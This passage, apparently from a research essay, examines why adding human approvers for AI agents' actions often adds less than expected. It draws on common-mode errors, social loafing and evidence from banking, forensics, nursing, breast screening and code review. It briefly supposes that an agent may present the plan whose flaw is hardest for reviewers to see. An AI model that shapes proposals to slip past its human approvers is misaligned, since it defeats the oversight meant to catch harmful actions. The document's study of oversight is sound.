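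Outdated documentation has a similar effect. In the Amazon outage that began with advice from an old internal wiki, a second engineer who checked the advice against the wiki would have found that they matched. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage. When an accident destroyed that part, the aircraft lost all its hydraulics.

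The best-documented case with several human approvers comes from banking. In August 2020, Citibank had to pay $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of its client Revlon, a cosmetics company. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the payment was part of a restructuring of loans that mostly had three years left to run. The bank's loan software, Flexcube, could handle the transaction only if staff entered it as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. To keep the principal from leaving the bank, staff had to redirect it to an internal account, called a wash account.

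Three people at Citibank approved a payment that mistakenly sent lenders almost $900 million: one entered it, another checked it and a senior manager gave final approval. Judge Jesse Furman, who heard the resulting lawsuit in a federal court in New York, found that all three believed they could hold back the principal by entering the wash account in a single field. The bank's manual said to enter it in two other fields as well. Flexcube, the bank's loan software, warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and all three expected the interest to leave.

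Furman ruled in 2021 that the lenders could keep the roughly $500 million they had not returned. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022, but the appeal was about who was entitled to the money, not how the mistake happened.

The second and third checks at Citibank added little to the first, because all three reviewers tested the payment against the same false belief. A fourth person with that belief would probably have approved it too, but someone who had just read the manual might well have stopped it. People approving an agent's actions could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an agent proposes to send 200,000 refund notices using a setting that everyone on the team believes restricts the messages to test accounts. If the setting only changes the sender's address, each approver will see that it is on and approve the messages.

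This failure shows that three people can make the same mistake even when the correct information is in a manual that any of them could have opened. We can't tell from one failure how often three-person approval works, because payments that a third reviewer stops don't lead to lawsuits.

### Knowing the first verdict

Many approval tools show the second reviewer that a colleague has already approved the change. Even a careful reviewer has reason to take this into account. In the invented queue of 1,100 changes from the beginning, 100, or about 9%, are harmful. The first reviewer approves 30 of these and 950 of the harmless ones, so only about 3% of the changes that reach the second reviewer are harmful.

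A second reviewer who knows this, and who weighs misses against false blocks as before, should need more suspicion before blocking. In the signal detection model, the criterion rises from 1.64 to about 2.18, and the second reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to about 50%. The pair then misses 15 harmful changes in 100 instead of 9, even though the noise in their impressions is independent and both are trying just as hard. Deferring like this may be sensible when judging one change, but it removes much of the reason for adding a second reviewer.

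In a famous FBI fingerprint error in 2004, the reviewers knew the earlier verdict, but the case is less clear-cut than people often assume. After bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid, Spanish police sent the FBI images of fingerprints from a bag of detonators. An examiner, Terry Green, searched a database and matched one print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case* sets out who checked the match. While still comparing the two prints, Green showed them to his unit chief, Michael Wieners, who thought they looked like a good match. Wieners then asked John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years of experience, to be the official verifier. As was normal at the FBI, Massey knew a colleague had already declared a match, and he confirmed it. Wieners noticed differences between the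 prints but accepted Green's explanation for them. Two more examiners looked informally and also noticed differences, but neither had time to study the prints properly.

The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the Spanish police reported on 19 May that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was released the next day.

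Soon afterwards, the FBI convened a panel of seven fingerprint experts, which concluded that knowledge of Green's verdict had "tainted" the later checks. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* did not find enough evidence to conclude that the FBI's procedure had biased Massey. He declined to be interviewed and left no record of his reasoning, though other witnesses described a careful examination. Wieners admitted that his respect for Green and Massey had biased him, but he was not acting as a formal verifier.

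The Inspector General put more weight on the similarity of the prints. As many as ten details in Mayfield's print corresponded in position to details in Daoud's, which is extremely unusual. The resemblance also misled Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert who had no FBI colleagues to please. If the prints would have fooled most reviewers however they worked, the case is mainly an example of a hard action. Moses's error is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because he knew the FBI's answer too and later described how his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

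Green also made a related error. He charted fifteen details that the two prints seemed to share, but five of them had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The Inspector General found that the examiners had seen clear features in Mayfield's print and then read them into blurred parts of the print from Madrid. Successive approvers who read an agent's explanation before looking at the logs could each make the same mistake.

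Searching a database made the comparison even harder. A search through tens of millions of people's prints returns the most similar ones, so if the right person isn't in the database, the best candidate is likely to be unusually easy to mistake for a match. One member of the panel had encountered 25 to 30 false identifications over 14 years on a certification board, and all but one began with a computer search, though this means less without knowing what share of all comparisons began that way. An agent that looks for a plan it can justify may similarly discard the plans with obvious problems and present the one whose problem is hardest to see.

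The most useful evidence about the FBI's second checks comes from cases other than Mayfield's. When a verifier disagreed with an examiner, a supervisor or unit chief had to settle the dispute. Wieners had been a unit chief since 2001 and had never had to settle one, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Perhaps the first examiners were extremely careful because they knew that someone would check their work. The Inspector General also raised the possibility that verification was not a significant screen. A company whose second approver has never refused anything can't tell from the approvals alone which explanation applies.

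### Talking it over

Discussion may not solve these problems, because reviewers can fail to share what only one of them knows. In 1985, the social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best on the full set of facts. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member had read only some of that candidate's good points, fewer than a quarter of groups did, even though the four members together had all of them. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no single member can see the right answer but the group could work it out by pooling what its members know.

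Probability explains part of this. If each person who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to only one person comes up 40% of the time, one known to both members of a pair comes up 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and one known to all four members of a group comes up 87% of the time. Discussion therefore tends to repeat what everyone already knows. The students also formed opinions from their own incomplete facts before the discussion, and in many groups most members already preferred the wrong candidate.

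Two approvers discussing the database deletion could go wrong in the same way. Both can see that the table is large, the page is slow and the agent's search found no code that uses the old rows. One also half remembers that the refunds team does something with old orders at the end of each month. They spend five minutes on the backup and the best time to run the command, and agree that the deletion is safe. The person who remembers the refunds team doesn't mention it because they don't realise it matters, and the other doesn't know to ask.

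This example is an extrapolation, since students comparing fictional candidates are in a very different situation from engineers reviewing commands. Discussion worked much better in the gauge experiment by Sorkin, Hays and West, where groups gave nearly ideal weight to the members with clearer screens. But those students only had to convey how strongly their gauges pointed to one answer or the other. Approvers often need to convey a particular fact, and one of them has to think of it first. If neither approver knows about the refunds job, they will approve the deletion however long they discuss it.

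## How sharing the job reduces each reviewer's effort

A second approver who could have found out about the refunds job may not bother to look, because a colleague is checking the same deletion. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. Loafing makes each reviewer catch fewer than 70 of every 100 harmful changes, whereas reviewers with overlapping errors still catch 70 each, but mostly the same ones. Deferring to a colleague's verdict raises a reviewer's criterion but leaves d′ unchanged. Loafing lowers d′, because a reviewer who doesn't open the logs has less information to go on.

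These problems can occur together, but they need different remedies. Choosing the second approver from the refunds team should make the two approvers less likely to make the same mistakes, but it helps little if the second only skims the request.

### Why a careful check pays less in a pair

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 70 of 100 harmful changes and one who skims catches 20 (an invented figure). When a reviewer works alone, taking care stops 50 more harmful changes than skimming. If a careful colleague whose errors are independent also reviews the changes, the colleague would stop 35 of those 50 anyway, so the first reviewer's care stops only 15 more. Taking care still takes just as long, so even a reviewer who wants only what is best for the shop might decide to spend the time on something else.

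If both reviewers skim because each trusts the other to be careful, the pair catches 36 of every 100 harmful changes, about half as many as one careful reviewer would catch alone.

Shared credit and blame weaken the incentive further. The log records "approved" whether a reviewer spent twenty minutes on a request or ten seconds. If the deletion goes wrong, each reviewer can point out that the other approved it too. The psychologists Steven Karau and Kipling Williams built their theory of social loafing on this kind of reasoning. In their theory, as *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) summarises it, people work hard on a collective task only to the degree that they expect their own effort to help bring about a result they value.

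In a 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies of social loafing, Karau and Williams found that people put less effort into collective tasks than individual ones, by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If effort follows a bell curve, the average person in a group worked less hard than about two-thirds of the people working alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), a paper on loafing beside a robot, lists conditions from the meta-analysis that make the effect stronger. People loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual work, when they see little value in the task, when their partner performs well, and when group members' contributions duplicate one another.

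An approval queue can easily meet all these conditions. The company may not record how many harmful actions each approver catches, approving is a chore on top of the approver's own work, the other approver is competent, and both do the same check.

The effect also appears in tasks that require only attention. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a computer screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

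### Pairs checking an automated plant

Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Technische Universität Berlin, and colleagues ran the experiments that most resemble an approval queue. Volunteers ran a simulated control room for a chemical plant. An automatic system reported the state of one reaction chamber after another and the action it would take, such as lowering the temperature. The volunteer could click to see the raw readings and take manual control if the system was wrong. A full check required two readings. The volunteer also had to divide their attention between this task and two others, ordering chemicals and changing coolant.

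In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel randomly assigned 46 people to three groups. Those who believed a crewmate was watching the same system checked it significantly less than those who worked alone, and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. The effect was smaller in the third group, whose members also had a crewmate but expected feedback afterwards on their individual monitoring.

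Cymek, Jahn and Manzey then asked whether two loafing people still do better than one person. Their 36 participants each saw 144 chambers over about 48 minutes. Partners sat at separate workstations, divided by a partition, and could not talk. The researchers told them that only the team's performance counted, so both would get credit if either caught an error. The last row of the table is a calculation that assumes each partner independently chooses which chambers to check.

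| Who checked | Chambers fully checked, of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 112.3 |
| Each member of a pair | 84.6 |
| At least one member of a pair | 125.0 |
| At least one member, if both had worked as hard as a person alone | 137.0 |

Each member of a pair made 25% fewer full checks than a person working alone. Coverage averaged 125.0 for pairs and 112.3 for people working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person. The averages suggest a smaller loss, since pairs kept about half of the extra coverage that two fully attentive people would have provided, but the experiment was too small to distinguish half the gain from none.

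The pairs also lost most of their lead after roughly the first eight minutes, as people working alone checked more and more while members of pairs checked slightly less.

Members of pairs did not report being less motivated than people working alone, and they rated their own performance no differently. A company therefore probably can't detect loafing by asking its approvers.

The automatic system never failed in that experiment, so it measured only how often people checked. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments that also counted the failures people found. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than participants working alone. Together, the two members of a pair found no more failures than one person working alone. But when participants expected feedback on their individual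 performance after the experiment, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than single people.

This is the strongest evidence in the group because it shows the loss in actual catches and what removes it. People in both kinds of pair had a partner, so having one can't explain the difference between them. Expecting feedback was enough to remove the loss, since the feedback was due only after the work was over.

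### How much effort a pair can afford to lose

A pair stops being useful when its joint miss rate rises to the miss rate of one person working alone. For a person who alone misses 30% of harmful actions, the break-even miss rate m for each member of the pair solves

m² + φm(1 − m) = 0.30

If errors are independent, m is 54.8%, so each member catches 45.2% of harmful actions, 35% less than the 70% that one person catches alone. If φ is 0.4, m is 44.8% and each member catches 55.2%, so a loss of only 21% cancels the whole benefit. The next table gives the break-even loss for other starting points.

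| Catch rate of one person alone | Break-even loss, independent errors | Break-even loss, φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 28% |
| 70% | 35% | 21% |
| 90% | 24% | 10% |

Good reviewers can afford to lose less, because one good reviewer leaves little for another to catch.

If the shop's two reviewers each caught 25% fewer problems, as Cymek's participants did, their catch rates would fall from 70% to 52.5%. The pair would still catch about 77% of harmful changes if their errors were independent. With a φ of 0.4, they would catch about 67%, less than the 70% that one reviewer catches alone. A 25% loss could also have wiped out the benefit of a second person in Cymek's experiments. This would happen if a person working alone catches about 89% of failures and errors are independent, or about 59% with a φ of 0.4.

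The loss may grow with the size of the group. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a 2004 calculation by Scott Sagan about redundant security forces at nuclear sites. Sagan supposed that each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Under that assumption, two or three people do better than one, but larger crews eventually do worse. The table applies a similar loss to the shop, multiplying every reviewer's catch rate by 0.85 each time someone joins. It uses the beta-binomial model for the column with overlapping errors.

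| Reviewers | Each reviewer's catch rate | Group's catch rate, independent errors | Group's catch rate, φ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 50.6% | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 43.0% | 89.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 36.5% | 89.7% | 67.0% |

With overlapping errors, a second reviewer adds four catches per hundred harmful changes, a third reduces the total by one, and five catch fewer than one reviewer alone. The 15% is an assumption, and φ might change as people put in less effort. Still, overlapping errors and reduced effort can together make a third approver harmful even when neither is extreme.

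### Two-person flight crews

An older experiment with a simulated aircraft also found no benefit from a second person, but it is harder to interpret. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with two-person crews, and Skitka's NASA report gives the details. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 crews. They flew the aircraft with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. A computer aid announced events that required a response, but it missed six of them and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

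On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither number changed significantly when participants had a second crew member, were told that they must verify the aid's instructions, or saw the word "Verify" added to each instruction on the screen. Explaining how people come to rely too much on such aids reduced the number of wrong instructions participants followed, from 3.84 under the usual training to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed.

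If both members of a crew had watched as closely as a person alone and had missed events independently, crews would have missed about 1.5 fewer of the six events than people working alone. By a rough calculation from the published spread of scores, an experiment with 48 crews and 48 people working alone would almost certainly have detected that difference. With a φ of 0.4, the expected difference is about 0.85 events, which the experiment could have failed to detect. The absence of a crew effect therefore counts against the simple multiplication but leaves room for a modest gain.

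Skitka's results also don't show that anyone loafed, because Skitka did not measure how often each person looked at the gauges. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A busy or quiet co-pilot could have produced the same result as a lazy one. This resembles an approval in which the second person has other work to finish and must persuade a colleague to stop the action.

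### Checking one after the other

Approvers often act one after another. Most experiments have instead looked at two people working at the same time, as *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* points out. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a 2022 experiment in which Cymek and Manzey had two people check the quality of chemical products in turn. The second person could see how well the first was doing. When the first made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often, and so missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

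When an approver's colleague has overlooked nothing in a hundred requests, reading the logs for the next one seems pointless. The approver then stops reading them and may not notice when the colleague makes a mistake.

Hiding the first verdict would keep the second approver from learning how reliable the first is, but it would probably not eliminate loafing. The pairs in the Berlin control-room experiment could not see each other's answers either, and their members still made a quarter fewer checks, apparently because they knew someone else was responsible for the same job.

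In the dissertation *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) predicted loafing in two experiments on non-destructive testing, which is used to find defects in safety-critical parts such as those in nuclear plants, but found none. People who believed that someone else would repeat their inspection worked as hard as people who inspected alone. Those who inspected second, and who heard that the first inspector was more experienced, performed better. Bertović's possible explanations are the limitations of the method and social compensation, in which people work harder to make up for a partner they expect to do badly.

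Compensation does not quite fit people who thought their partner was an expert. The result may differ from Cymek and Manzey's because Bertović's participants had only a description of the first inspector's experience, while Cymek and Manzey's watched their partner get almost everything right. If so, a colleague's seniority matters less than a long run of correct approvals. Neither set of experiments tested this directly.

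Working closely together may not help either. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently identified the trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. Members of the collaborating pairs may have left some of the looking to each other, or one may have talked the other into a mistake, but the accuracy scores alone don't show which. This comparison between pairs also doesn't show how much either kind gained over a single person.

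### Pairs that lost little

Pairs don't always loaf. In the gauge experiment by Sorkin, Hays and West, pairs were about 90% efficient, where efficiency is the square of the ratio between a group's actual d′ and the d′ of an ideal group with the same members. On the hardest version of the task, pairs with independent screens reached 95% of the ideal d′ of 1.07, which gives an efficiency of 0.95 squared, or about 0.90.

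The ideal d′ grows with the square root of the number of members, so efficiency can also be read as the fraction of members who are, in effect, contributing. A pair at 90% efficiency has the equivalent of 1.8 contributing members. By the same calculation, groups of four on the hardest version had about 2.7 and groups of seven about 3.2, although the groups had different members and the figures are only approximate.

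The loss in larger groups could come from lower effort or from poor use of what the members noticed. To separate the two, Sorkin, Hays and West ran a second experiment that measured each member's efficiency, the squared ratio of that person's d′ to the d′ of a perfect reader of the same display. Efficiency was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 in groups of three to five, but only 0.3 to 0.5 in groups of eight to ten. The midpoints of those ranges imply that members' sensitivity fell by about a quarter. The researchers concluded that people in large groups put less effort into their own part of the task, while the groups combined their members' judgments well.

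These students may have loafed less in pairs than the Berlin participants because they had only one job, so ignoring the gauges would not have freed time for anything else. They also had to discuss each trial with their partner, who would soon have noticed if they had nothing to contribute. Two approvers who have to explain their reasons to each other are in a similar position, but most approvers have plenty of other work and need only click a button.

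### Accountability outside the laboratory

Cymek's results suggest that making people individually accountable restores their effort, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect from holding some professional pilots accountable for their performance. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or gave wrong directions. Those who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had tried to make them feel that way. The researchers found this correlation afterwards, and it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check things.

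The type of accountability may also matter. Cymek's participants expected feedback on how well they had done one specific task, which is more concrete than a general sense of being answerable. Approvers whose names are logged know that someone could question them later, but they get no such feedback unless somebody finds out which approved actions were harmful.

None of these experiments had two people approve an AI agent's actions, and most of them used students who faced no consequences for missing a failure. An engineer who could cause an outage has more reason to be careful. But approvers may work together for months, and members of the Berlin pairs were already checking less by the end of 48 minutes.

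The control-room task probably also exaggerates how much effort matters, because anyone who opened both readings could see whether the system was right. Reading the database deletion request more carefully would not reveal the refunds job, so a reviewer who skims it does almost as well as one who reads every word. Loafing mainly makes reviewers miss actions that a careful reader would recognise as harmful, though in the earlier example with easy and hard actions, those were nearly all of the extra catches from adding a second reviewer.

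## What double review has achieved in medicine and software

Hospitals, breast-screening programmes and software companies have used second reviewers for decades, and some have measured how much the second reviewer adds. In the best measurements, a second reviewer catches roughly ten more of every hundred errors or cancers. That is about half the gain expected if the two reviewers made independent errors and each worked as hard as they do alone.

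### Two nurses checking one dose

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient, especially if the patient is a child or the drug is risky, such as insulin. The second nurse's job is much like a second approver's.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed research up to October 2018 and found 13 studies with usable numbers. Only three were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

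Three of the studies were randomised trials. The largest, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards. The wards recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, so it took about 1,160 second checks to prevent one recorded error. Some types of error were recorded only if staff reported them, so the true rates were probably higher. A 2016 trial of insulin injections seemed to show a clear benefit, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers accounted for each nurse giving many injections.

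Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) reported the third trial in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. They had 43 pairs of nurses care for a simulated patient, and planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. According to Koyama and colleagues, 9% of the single-check group noticed the wrong dose and 54% the wrong drug, compared with 33% and 100% of the double-check group. Two-thirds of the double-check group therefore still missed the wrong dose. If two nurses checked independently at the single-check rates, at least one would notice the wrong dose 17% of the time and the wrong drug 79% of the time, so the double-check group did better than independent checking predicts. But the groups were small and handled different drugs. The double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group handled midazolam, a sedative, and nurses may be warier of insulin.

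Evidence from real wards is less promising. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes an observational study in a children's hospital whose policy required two nurses to check most doses independently. Observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses. When the policy required a double check, the nurses did one 93% of the time but shared information as they went, such as the drug's name. They checked independently only 1% of the time.

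Doses that got a required double check had 72 errors per 100, and doses where nurses skipped or shortened it had 71. The second group had only 231 doses, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit. It does show that a record of two signatures is weak evidence that two people checked separately. When double-checking was optional, the doses nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a second opinion has a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for.

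Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months, among 4,417 patients, reported errors, deaths and lengths of stay did not increase. Staff reports miss many errors, so this is better evidence against a large benefit from double checks than against a small one.

### A trial of truly independent checks

*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of whether independent double checks catch more medication errors than single checks. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair used both methods, in random order, and there were 640 chances across all pairs to detect planted errors.

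Nurses checking alone detected 66.3% of the errors, and pairs detected 77.7%. If the two nurses had missed errors independently and checked as carefully as they would alone, they would have detected about 89%, so the second nurse provided about half of the expected gain. Checking in pairs took about five minutes longer for each set of medications.

Reduced effort and overlapping misses, the causes described in the last two sections, both seem to have contributed to the shortfall. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect a planted error in a pair than alone. If this was true of both nurses, each detected about 60% of the errors, and the pair would have detected about 84% if their misses were independent. By this rough estimate, pairs missed about five more errors in every hundred because of reduced effort and about six more because their misses overlapped.

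The average combines very different results for experienced and inexperienced nurses. Nurses with at least five years' experience detected 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with an independent double check, close to the 86% expected if the two checkers missed errors independently. Those with less experience detected 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a double check, a drop that could be due to chance. They also loafed most, detecting 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker of two. These subgroups are too small to show that junior approvers never benefit from a second check, but the result is a reason not to assume that they benefit most.

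Westbrook argues that hospitals should end mandatory double checks. This goes further than the trial alone justifies, since independent checks did catch more errors. But her case also rests on practicality, because nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said that they could not do independent checks on a busy ward. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip these checks, lists frequent interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* argues instead that such checks are worth the effort if hospitals use them selectively and do them properly. It also notes that many practitioners see double checks mainly as a way to share responsibility, the attitude that encourages loafing.

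Better evidence may come from a five-year British programme, begun in January 2025, that plans to compare hospital wards before and after they switch to single checks (Halligan, 2025). Its preliminary feasibility study received ethical approval only in June 2026, according to the ISRCTN trial registry.

Nurses can check a dose against a written order, which usually shows the correct answer. Some approvals allow a similar check. If an agent proposes to pay an invoice, both approvers can compare the amount and account number with the original document, so the nursing results are a reasonable guide. They are a poorer guide to the database deletion, because no document the approvers see mentions the refunds job.

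### Two readers of one mammogram

In breast screening, the European standard is for two people to read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), while one reader is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Recalling her is like blocking an AI agent's action, and missing a cancer is like approving a harmful action.

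Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screenings. Two radiologists read each one without knowing the other's verdict, and either could recall the woman for further tests. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader's led to another 82, an increase of 13%, and to 530 additional false alarms.

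Catch rates also depend on the cancers that both readers missed. Doctors diagnosed 162 of these between screenings, and the screening programme found six more by following up the suspicions of the staff who took the images. These bring the total to 866 known cancers, of which the first reader caught 71% and the pair 81%. The first reader's miss rate of 29% happens to be close to the 30% in the shop example.

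If the second reader was as good as the first and their errors were independent, the pair would have caught 92% of the cancers. The second reader caught only 82 of the 250 cancers that the first had missed, about one in three, which gives a φ of about 0.54. Some of the cancers diagnosed between screenings were probably not visible on the mammogram. No reader could have caught those, so φ for the visible cancers was probably lower.

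Most of the extra catches seem to come from better judgement rather than a greater willingness to recall women. By the signal detection formula, a single reader who recalled as many healthy women as the pair did would have caught about 74% of the cancers. Greater willingness to recall therefore accounts for three of the nine or ten extra catches per hundred cancers. The second reader added few false alarms, probably because the two readers tended to worry about the same harmless shadows. Overlap between reviewers is an advantage here, because a second reviewer adds fewer false blocks when both wrongly refuse the same actions.

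The study may still overstate the second reader's benefit. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently without a colleague to catch what they miss, so a first reader working alone might have found more than 616 cancers. The cancers that only the second reader found were also less aggressive on average. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found, and some of these might never have harmed the patient. An organisation that counts a second approver's catches should likewise record how much damage each action would have done.

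Finding one extra cancer took about 1,200 second readings. The Dutch programme could afford this because each screening cost €66 in 2014 and less than a tenth of that went on radiologists. However, Posso and colleagues, cited by Coolen and colleagues, studied a programme where readers had to settle their disagreements. They found no significant increase in cancers detected and judged double reading not to be cost-effective.

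### A better picture or a second reader

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, offers another measure of overlap. Four readers separately assessed each of 24,301 women, two using ordinary digital mammograms and two using tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. Together, the four readers' alarms led to cancer diagnoses in 230 women.

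The two mammogram readers found 146 and 152 of these cancers, and 175 between them. If their errors had been independent, they would have found about 202. The correlation between their errors (φ) was about 0.51, close to the Dutch figure, although the method is different. Here, the tomosynthesis readers had found most of the cancers that both mammogram readers missed, so those cancers must have been visible in some kind of image.

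The two tomosynthesis readers found 194 and 189 cancers, each more than the two mammogram readers found together. These counts leave out false alarms, so they aren't enough to tell which arrangement is better overall. But they are a reason to compare adding a second approver with giving the first one better evidence, such as the list of every job that reads the database.

### Knowing that a colleague has raised an alarm

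In English breast screening, the second reader can sometimes see the first reader's verdict. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared about 382,000 women whose second reader could not see it with about 737,000 whose second reader could. When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers who could see the verdict were more likely to agree with it, disagreeing 33.0% of the time compared with 38.6% for those who could not.

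When the first reader had not raised an alarm, knowing this made almost no difference to the second reader's decisions. Among women attending for the first time, the second reader recalled an estimated 2.33% if blinded to the first reader's decision and 2.32% if not. This is the more useful comparison for approvals, because a second approver normally sees only requests that the first has approved. These readers don't seem to have become less suspicious when a colleague had raised no alarm, although in theory a sensible reviewer should.

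But the women were not randomly assigned. First readers, who had no earlier verdict to see, also recalled fewer women in the blinded group, so the screening centres must have differed in other ways. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a larger effect. Screening there caught 83% of cancers with blinded second readers and 76% with unblinded ones. The blinded readers also sent more healthy women for biopsies, so part of the difference may have come from a greater readiness to recall.

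The English programme also shows what happens when more people examine the disagreements. When the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a group decided. The counts below cover all centres, blinded and unblinded.

| | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 58,863 | 8,783 |
| Two readers, with others settling disagreements | 45,768 | 9,656 |

The full process found 10% more cancers and recalled 22% fewer women. The 10% figure may be slightly too high, because a cancer that the first reader flagged and the group wrongly dismissed might never have been credited to that reader. Still, the extra readers found more cancers while reducing false alarms, which is impossible if either reviewer can block an action alone. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, an additional AI-assisted review found 24 cancers that two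 human readers had missed, but it also led to 70 more recalls.

### Proofreaders and plant operators

Outside health care, the results are mostly poor. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) covers nine studies: two in aviation, three in chemical manufacturing and four psychology experiments on proofreading or visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. These studies probably overlap with the cockpit and control-room experiments in the last section, so they should not count as nine new pieces of evidence.

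A Japanese experiment found a clear gain from working in pairs, but mainly for one kind of error. In *Why are four eyes better than two?*, Nihei, Terashima and colleagues (2002) asked 16 students working alone and 16 pairs to find 20 misprints in two texts. Each pair shared one booklet and discussed what they found. Half were surface errors, such as a missing letter, and half were contextual errors, such as "nurse" in place of "doctor", which a reader could find only by following the meaning.

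| Kind of misprint (10 of each) | Found by one person | Found by a pair | Expected from two people with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 2.4 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Contextual | 3.9 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

For surface errors, the pairs did better than two independent readers would have. Nihei and colleagues think that talking about the errors interrupted people's usual way of reading, in which they follow the meaning and miss small slips. For contextual errors, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The pairs also took 50% longer than one person, so they used about three times the total working time.

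Two approvers reading a command together might therefore be good at spotting a mistyped table name. The deletion that breaks the refunds job is more like a contextual error, because every word of the command is correct and the harm depends on something outside it. The comparison is loose, since the students had all the text they needed to find the contextual errors, while the approvers would have to look outside the request.

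A second check can also affect how people treat other checks. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, report on their consultancy's work for a British nuclear operator, where two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff relied on someone else to spot errors and came to take other safety-critical checks less seriously, including ones meant to be independent. This is a consultancy's account of one site and has no error counts. But it suggests that a company requiring two approvals for trivial actions may lead its staff to review serious ones less carefully, an effect that a comparison of catch rates would not show.

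### Code review

Software teams have long had colleagues review changes before adding them to a program. Rigby and Bird (2013), in *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices*, compared projects at Microsoft, AMD and Google with open-source projects and found that reviews typically involved two reviewers, even though the projects worked very differently. They took this as a sign that two is about the right number.

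The agreement on two reviewers is suggestive, because projects with different pressures could have settled on one or five. But it only shows where teams found a tolerable balance between effort and benefit, and they may not have known how many defects a third reviewer would catch. Rigby and Bird had only indirect measures of defects found. They also showed that review spreads knowledge, increasing the number of files a developer knows about by 66% to 150%. A team might sensibly keep a second reviewer for that reason alone, but a colleague learns much less from approving an agent's one-off command.

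For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known security flaws. No developer found every flaw, so a company that wanted to find them all would have needed several reviewers. More experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that the developers differed partly in how readily they reported something as a flaw.

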